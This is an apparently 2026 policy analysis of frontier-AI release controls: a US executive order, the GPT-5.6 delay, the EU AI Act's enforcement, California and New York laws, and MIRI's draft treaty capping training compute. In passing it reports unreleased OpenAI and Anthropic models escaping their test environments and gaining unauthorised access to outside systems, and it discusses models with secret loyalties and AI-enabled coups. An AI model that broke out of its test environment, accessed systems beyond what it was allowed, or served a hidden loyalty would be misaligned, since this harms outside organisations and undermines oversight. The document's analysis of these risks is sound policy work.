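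The order that Trump signed on 2 June gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that crosses a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not be covered.

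Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Developers and the government choose those partners together. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else gets it, and it does not specify what happens if the government's testers find something alarming.

The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs are most urgent. This could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where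 appropriate. Project Glasswing had mostly missed such organisations.

The clearinghouse has its own problems, however. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in 2027, and warned that a federal store of threat data and model details could attract attackers. The NSA may also have mixed motives, because an unpatched flaw in foreign software can help it spy.

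Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A less noticed clause at the end prevents anyone from using the order to claim a legal right against the government. Presidents routinely include such a clause in executive orders. Here it means that a company left off a list of trusted partners cannot sue on the basis of the order.

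### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", saying officials had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites these events as evidence that companies now need official approval.

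| | Under the order | With GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models to review | The NSA applies a classified threshold, due by 1 August | Officials intervened five weeks before the deadline |
| Choosing early users | Developer and government choose together | OpenAI gave the government the partners' names |
| General release | No role for the government | OpenAI waited 12 days for a "green light" |

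OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether officials chose the partners or only received a list of their names, which would be a much smaller role. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, and by July officials were reportedly choosing who got access to new models. The White House has denied that it approves releases. The denial is accurate about the order, which OpenAI would not have violated by launching on the planned day, but it is harder to reconcile with what happened, since the company changed its plans at the government's request and launched the model widely only after officials had agreed.

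It is unclear how often the administration prevents or delays releases. In an August proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record supports "unspecified criteria" better than "regularly", because only the Anthropic and OpenAI cases are well documented. Other companies might have delayed models without announcing it.

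### The unpublished framework

The government finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later and announced a meeting with industry partners, but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

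In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the review framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, so secrecy favours the developers that are already ahead. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain's AISI, which depends on early access to models for its tests.

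Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses it considers most serious. These reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or the names of the officials who decide. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly argues that, although technical details may have to stay classified, the criteria for restricting a company should be public because companies cannot plan around unknown standards.

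### When a voluntary review becomes a licence

Pre-release testing can be truly voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed building on that arrangement by having developers show CAISI any model with important new abilities a few weeks before launch, so that officials could prepare. The developer would still decide when to release the model.

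The arrangement becomes licensing when a developer expects to be punished for ignoring the government's advice. By the time OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it had seen what happened after Anthropic, by the officials' account, refused a request. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as concern about security or a wish to keep government customers. But after 12 June, no large American developer could assume that it could refuse without consequences.

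A company that refuses could receive an export-control letter like Anthropic's, lose government contracts, or lose customers who fear a sudden shutdown. Its legal position would be fairly strong. Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute, and Ball and Frazier also conclude that the administration lacks the authority to require vetting. But a court case can take longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a developer with a product to sell will often be better off complying, even if it would win in court.

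The order therefore has some of the effects of a licensing law without the protections such a law would need. An informal request comes without the definite criteria, deadlines and access to a judge that courts called for in the encryption cases. Because the government denies that it approves releases, a company also has no refusal to appeal. When Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted against Fable 5 after its release and without agreed thresholds.

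People who want stricter regulation make the opposite complaint. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* objects that developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Both complaints can be right, because the most visible companies cannot easily refuse this administration, but a smaller developer might escape notice, and the next president could abandon the reviews.

### How officials could abuse the power

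Whoever decides on early access can favor friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. A president might delay one company's model while approving a rival's in which he or his family had invested, or officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center is a strong critic of Trump, but none of them would openly violate the order, and outsiders would have trouble discovering them. The James Madison Institute, which has very different politics, expects later administrations to use any such control over releases for political ends, however good the original intentions.

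Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has so far needed help from many people, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do that work, a leader might no longer need many people's help.

A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Developers can train models to refuse illegal orders, but a government that controls releases could press them to remove such limits. The Pentagon has already pressed Anthropic to drop limits in its contract terms, though as a customer rather than a reviewer.

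Someone involved in training could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seems neutral but serves one person. That model might pass the loyalty on to later models it helps build. Government testers might detect a loyalty planted by a company executive, but they would offer no protection against one planted at the government's own request. This is a good reason to have more than one reviewer.

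Exclusive access is the mechanism closest to the order. A small group whose models were far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design could overpower people who could normally resist it. The order gives security agencies up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it. On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Thirty days is a short lead, and the order calls for limits on what the government does with the models. The lead would become much more dangerous if officials could delay general release indefinitely while still using the model themselves.

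Government review can also reduce this danger, because without it only the developer may know what its best models can do. Davidson and colleagues worry about company executives as well as presidents. They recommend that several independent bodies, including the legislature, share access and oversight, whereas the order gives every official role to the executive branch. Their full scenario depends on AI doing most of the work of an army or a civil service, which no government has yet arranged, but favouritism in choosing early users could happen now.

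### Voters, courts and companies

Supporters of government control can reply that somebody has to decide who gets a dangerous model, and that an elected government is more accountable than a company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can hold hearings or pass a law. A hospital that Anthropic left out of Glasswing had no comparable power over Anthropic's management. Courts can restrain even officials who invoke national security, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

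This is a strong argument for giving public authorities the final decision, but it only weakly supports the current arrangement. Voters cannot judge a framework they have not read, and senators have had to write to the administration for basic information about it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises the concern that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security. Companies are also less free than the comparison suggests. They too have to obey the courts, and a customer Anthropic rejects may find a similar model at OpenAI, while a government can restrict every developer in its territory at once.

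Elections may not correct the problem quickly either. Members of the Congress elected in November want stronger AI regulation, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A law limiting the president's discretion over AI releases would therefore need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

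### Proposals for reform

Most of the proposed remedies would let the government keep reviewing models but limit what it can do in secret. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei calls for a power to block deployment. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes improving the existing voluntary scheme instead. The Center for American Progress and an article in War on the Rocks both call for Congress to write a limited power to restrict models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, consider development as well as release.

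| Proposal | Power over developers | Check on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Government may block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable | Protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
| Federation of American Scientists | Review stays voluntary | Outside assessors and published criteria for trusted partners |
| War on the Rocks | Narrow emergency restrictions | Written findings, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review |
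| Center for American Progress | Temporary restrictions | Disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override |
| Martin and Kelly | Constraints on development and deployment | Verification, reporting and independent audits |

The Federation objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't need money from AI developers. But they depend on the government and already work for the agencies that run the tests. They might catch technical errors, but they would be badly placed to resist a president who wanted to help a friendly company.

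The Federation's other idea is better suited to that problem. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure. Journalists, competitors and members of Congress could then compare the list of partners with the criteria. This would work only if the government also published the list, or at least showed it to Congress.

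Amodei's proposal deals with the harder case, in which a developer wants to release a model that is too dangerous. Requiring a finding from outside assessors would prevent officials from blocking a model arbitrarily. Much would depend on who chose and paid the assessors, since a company could look for a lenient one and a president could appoint a loyal one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the design, because large developers can afford an expensive assessment more easily than their smaller competitors. The costs should therefore be kept down, but the government should still have a lawful way to stop a release.

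Martin and Kelly argue that the development and deployment of frontier models can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Constraints on development would cover the models that companies use only internally, which a test just before launch would miss. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes examiners who work inside the companies, as examiners do at large banks. They would apply a published scale of hazards covering weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as hacking. Examiners with that much access could also become a means of political pressure, so they would need the same limits as the officials who decide on releases.

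Making any federal regulator independent of the president will be difficult. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours a commission of perhaps five members and sees a good argument for protecting it from political pressure. But given recent Supreme Court decisions, he doubts that Congress can stop a president from dismissing the members. A president could promise to respect their independence, but nobody could enforce the promise. The more dependable checks are therefore a right to go to court and a restriction that expires unless the government proves its case.

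The law would still have to define what the government must prove. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that officials should first show that the dangerous ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. This test is sensible for an emergency shutdown of one hosted model, but it would be too weak as a rule for every release because small marginal risks add up.

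The power to block releases would also require competent testers, and Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable, systematic assessments. Congress would have to fund any increase. But the administration could publish its framework, except for the classified tests, without a new law, and could commit to giving written reasons whenever it asks a company to delay a model.

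## Conditions set by law: the EU AI Act and US state laws

Unlike the American review of new models, the EU's AI Act has published duties, a named regulator and a route to court. A company can release a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, in the EU without permission, but it has to meet the Act's conditions. If it does not, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine it or restrict the model. California and New York have also passed laws for frontier models that mainly require disclosure.

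### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the most consequential change is a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models stayed largely the same, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the original compute threshold.

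The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that level. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe enough to exclude from this category. That is sensible, because other people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

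A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their compute in advance, so they often have to give notice before training begins. This gives the Commission early warning of a powerful model, but no right to approve it.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
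|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack | No | No | Yes |

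These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before that date. A developer can follow an official code of practice or show that it meets the duties in another way.

### The open-source exemption

The exemption removes only the duties in the first three rows of the table. The EU reasoned that a developer who publishes a model's weights, along with information about its design and use, has already been fairly transparent. Weights do not show what data a model was trained on, so the duties on copyright and training data remain.

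That reasoning does not apply to systemic risk, because publishing a powerful model does not test it for dangerous abilities and makes any mistake irreversible. Developers of models above the threshold therefore get no exemptions for using an open licence.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that people must pay to use and models whose licences forbid commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission. A licence may still contain reasonable safety restrictions.

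Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in July 2024. This is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because the model was already on the market. The model's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so it would have failed the open-source test even if Meta had used less compute to train it. Meta could argue that Llama 3.1 is no longer among the most advanced models, since the Commission expects that standard to rise over time.

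OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b three days after the duties began to apply. It reported that training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so training at full speed throughout would have used about 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is below the threshold, although the Act also counts compute spent on generating artificial training data, which could raise the total. If the model is below the threshold, OpenAI needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the licence is genuinely open.

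The presumption covers Llama 3.1 but probably not gpt-oss-120b, which is much better at science, mathematics and programming. The Commission could still designate gpt-oss-120b, but it would have to make a case for doing so.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so someone who makes a published model more dangerous this way may have no duties under the rules.

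### From a request to a restriction

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. The European Commission describes informal technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, the process can become steadily more intrusive:

1. The Commission requests documents, stating its legal reason and a deadline. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone.
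2. The AI Office consults representatives of the member states and then tests the model, either because the documents were insufficient or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
3. The Commission asks the developer to reduce a risk, if the tests have raised a serious and well-supported concern.
4. The Commission asks the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to demand unusually deep access, including the model's weights and everything the developer's employees can see. Testers can also make the developer stop logging their activity.

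In an urgent case, the same regulation lets the Commission order a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law and that serious harm may follow. This is the EU power closest to the US order against Fable 5. It has a clearer legal test, but the regulation sets no expiry date for such an order. A developer might challenge the power itself, since the Act's list of measures does not mention emergency orders and the Commission created them in a regulation about procedure.

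Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission request a restriction on a model and fine a company that ignores the request. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), understates these powers when he says that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can at most impose fines. But he is right that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online.

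### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first major case concerns models that escaped from tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

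The companies have a serious defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines limit this to internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Using an unreleased model to run customer service would probably count, but only testing the model's ability to hack might not.

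A better argument for the Commission is that the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Under the guidelines, this duty begins with the main training run. If everything before release were exempt, the duty to assess development risks would mean very little. This argument is strongest when the company later releases the model and much weaker when the company never intends to sell it, though models that are never sold may be the most dangerous.

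Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks it would need updating if the exemption covers such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental model starts acting in the real world. He is right about what the law should do, but a court has to decide what the current wording allows. Parliament could settle this more reliably by extending the duties to internal models above a certain level of ability.

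### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and forbidden them to release a model that posed too great a risk of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

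A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The legislature's original version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
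| Training compute that triggers the duties | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, open to rebuttal | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Annual revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No |
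| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its weights and responds to incidents. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. RAISE requires similar disclosures and sets up an office in New York's financial regulator to receive them.

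Neither state can block a release, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework commits it to withholding models with certain abilities, California can fine the developer for releasing one. A $1 million fine would hardly matter, since it is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the law's full duties. The law also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

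California's law covers internal models better than the EU's. Large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of those risks. But the duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report losing control of a model if it causes death or injury, and they must report a model deceiving them only under certain conditions. A company might therefore not have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

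The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, state rules like these. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal replacement. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and RAISE bind developers unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If Congress overrode them without imposing duties of its own, the main federal check on new models would be the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

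### Whether compute is still a useful trigger

A company can tell before it spends money on training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do, and a legal test based on ability would lead to more disputes. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect measure but considers it the most suitable one available.

The compute threshold becomes outdated as companies build larger computing clusters and more models that are no longer exceptional exceed it. Better training methods also allow models to reach a dangerous level with less compute, so the threshold misses them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to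 doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had, however, listed a review among the Commission's plans for the year.

Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, the American figure, would solve the problem of covering too many models, releasing Llama 3.1 from the strictest duties, but it would still miss efficient models like gpt-oss. It would be better to use a compute threshold to trigger notification and a short set of tests, and to base the heavier duties on the results. The Act already permits something close to this through rebuttal and designation, but the Commission would have to use both much more actively.

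### Who bears the burden

Critics also argue that rules of this kind favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more revenue. The American laws partly avoid this by applying their full duties only to companies with high revenue. The EU has no such revenue threshold, and its fines can take a larger share of a small developer's turnover. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion risks €1.5 billion, while one with a turnover of €50 million risks €15 million, or 30%. The Act gives small firms a lower maximum for many other violations, but not for these.

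A foreign developer can also shift its duties onto a European company by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it may become legally responsible for the model. A start-up would then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train. It would probably choose a hosted model from a large American company instead, which would increase the dependence that many European governments want to reduce.

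Supporters can reply that uncertain rules are worse for small companies than strict ones. Amy Worley, a data protection specialist, told Axios, "We need a standard," and she thinks the Act at least provides one. A start-up can read the Act, but only selected companies have seen the American review framework. The Act also covers American, Chinese and European developers alike if they offer a model in the EU, and they can take the Commission to court. These are substantial advantages over a confidential letter or an informal request.

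The drawback is that the EU's process is slow. The US government cut off Fable 5 three days after its launch, whereas the Commission was still considering whether to open proceedings five months after the July incidents. Delay is acceptable when the Commission is deciding whether to fine a company for past conduct, but it would be dangerous if a model were about to help people cause serious harm. The emergency power exists for that case, and the EU could make it safer by giving each order an expiry date.

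The AI Office may also be too small to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With too few testers, the Commission would have to rely largely on what developers tell it and would struggle to restrict a model before its weights were public.

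## Limits on AI research and training

The laws in the EU, California and New York let companies train models of any size if they meet testing and disclosure conditions. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to limit training itself and research into better methods. Most of them fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work, and think nobody yet knows how to keep it under human control. Rules about release would come too late if a model became dangerous while its developer was still testing it, and the escapes of July 2026 happened at that stage.

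### Falling compute requirements

A cap on training compute works only while dangerous abilities need a lot of compute, and better methods keep reducing the amount. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a model that once took 10,000 chips to train would take 1,000.

A halving time of eight months roughly matches a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold annual fall, or a halving every 4.6 months. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

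| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |

Efficiency gains can come in sudden jumps that these averages don't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, at the scale of 2023 models, to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The total gain was much lower at very small scales, so someone with a home computer may benefit less than the table suggests. However, another new design could make a compute cap obsolete with little warning.

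Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, and warns that AI systems able to do AI research could make methods improve faster. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips to detect the development of equally capable AI. People who want a lasting cap therefore usually want to restrict research too.

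### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

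Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Both would sit on an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. The treaty's main limits concern training.

| Kind of training | Rule | Time for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed | About a week |
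| New model, from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Two years |
| New model, above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned | About ten weeks |

The ban begins at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have stopped OpenAI from training gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by MIRI's figures. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because methods will have improved before any treaty takes effect. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses, and the technical body could change them within days in an emergency.

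Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies could keep owning their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

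The research limits cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better designs and manufacturing for AI chips. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

The exceptions are fairly broad. Existing models could stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the training limit by mid-2025. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, medicine or self-driving cars.

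Countries that broke the treaty would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks or destroy its chips by military force, even in a country that never signed. MIRI justifies this as self-defence, because it believes one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. A government that thinks the risk is small would see this clause as permission for others to attack its data centres, so the treaty could cause a war if its members disagreed about the danger.

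MIRI expects the halt to last for decades if necessary. It admits that governments do not yet want a halt, so it suggests starting with transparency measures and adding the limits in stages.

The delay has already weakened the plan. MIRI let existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that they could advance AI research much by themselves. It warned that once models could do so, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. By late 2026, the leading companies' unreleased models had become much better at AI research, according to people who spoke to Mills. Under a treaty signed now, governments would have to monitor what those models do, and MIRI does not know how difficult that would be.

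### Cheating and surveillance

One objection is that honest countries would stop while others continued in secret. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find any site with about 10,000 H100s, because such a site needs a large building and a lot of electricity. MIRI is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and thinks those with fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find.

At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 12 days, and 100 chips could do it in about four months, so small-scale cheating would be easy. But 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which California's law applies. A cheat could break the treaty without coming close to the largest models, unless better methods compensated for the smaller amount of computation. The treaty's success would then depend on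 the research limits, which are harder to verify.

A country could also obstruct the inspectors. Surprise inspections of suspected sites need the executive council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI expects both to rely heavily on their own spying and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. That expectation is realistic, but an agency that finds a suspicious building may still be unable to prove what is inside it.

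To enforce the research limits, governments would interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Watching them would be feasible, but tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group with an unusual idea might need only ordinary computers.

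MIRI accepts that a government could abuse these powers, but argues that an unrestricted race is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. This will persuade only someone who believes that superintelligence may arrive soon and that the treaty would prevent it. To anyone else, the surveillance is a certain harm that is doubtful to bring any benefit. MIRI's better argument is that allowing research to continue may lead to more intrusive surveillance. If methods keep improving, enforcing a cap on training will eventually require governments to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers wrong even if possible.

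### Classifying AI research

American officials may already have considered secrecy rules for AI. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen described a conversation with members of the Biden administration while explaining his support for Trump. According to Fortune (2024), he claimed they had told him that the government made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and that they could "classify any area of math" that seemed to be leading in a bad direction. He called the quotation verbatim.

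Andreessen did not name the officials, and his firm invests in AI start-ups that regulation might harm. He repeated his complaints in December, calling the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He also claimed that the administration wanted only a few large AI companies, working closely with the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman denied this in an interview covered in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, saying "I don't think it's true" and adding that he had met officials and never heard such a plan. His denial did not cover the remark about classification, for which the only source is Andreessen's account of a private meeting. The administration's public measures were much milder.

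If an official did make the remark, it was historically inaccurate, because important nuclear secrets leaked within a few years. MIRI cites the rules on restricted data as a precedent for its research limits, but concedes that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it works.

AI methods may be easier to contain than encryption was, because testing them takes more computing power than a laptop has. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, a researcher without many chips will struggle to tell whether a new idea works. Most scientists also want a legal job and a salary, so a ban on funding and publication would discourage many of them even if it could not stop everyone. But the ban could not recall methods that are already public, and nobody knows how much further progress those methods allow.

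### Secrecy and safety research

Secrecy can also make AI more dangerous by hiding mistakes, because outside researchers cannot criticise a training method they have never seen. Much safety work is hard to separate from capability work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and an official would have to decide whether to allow it.

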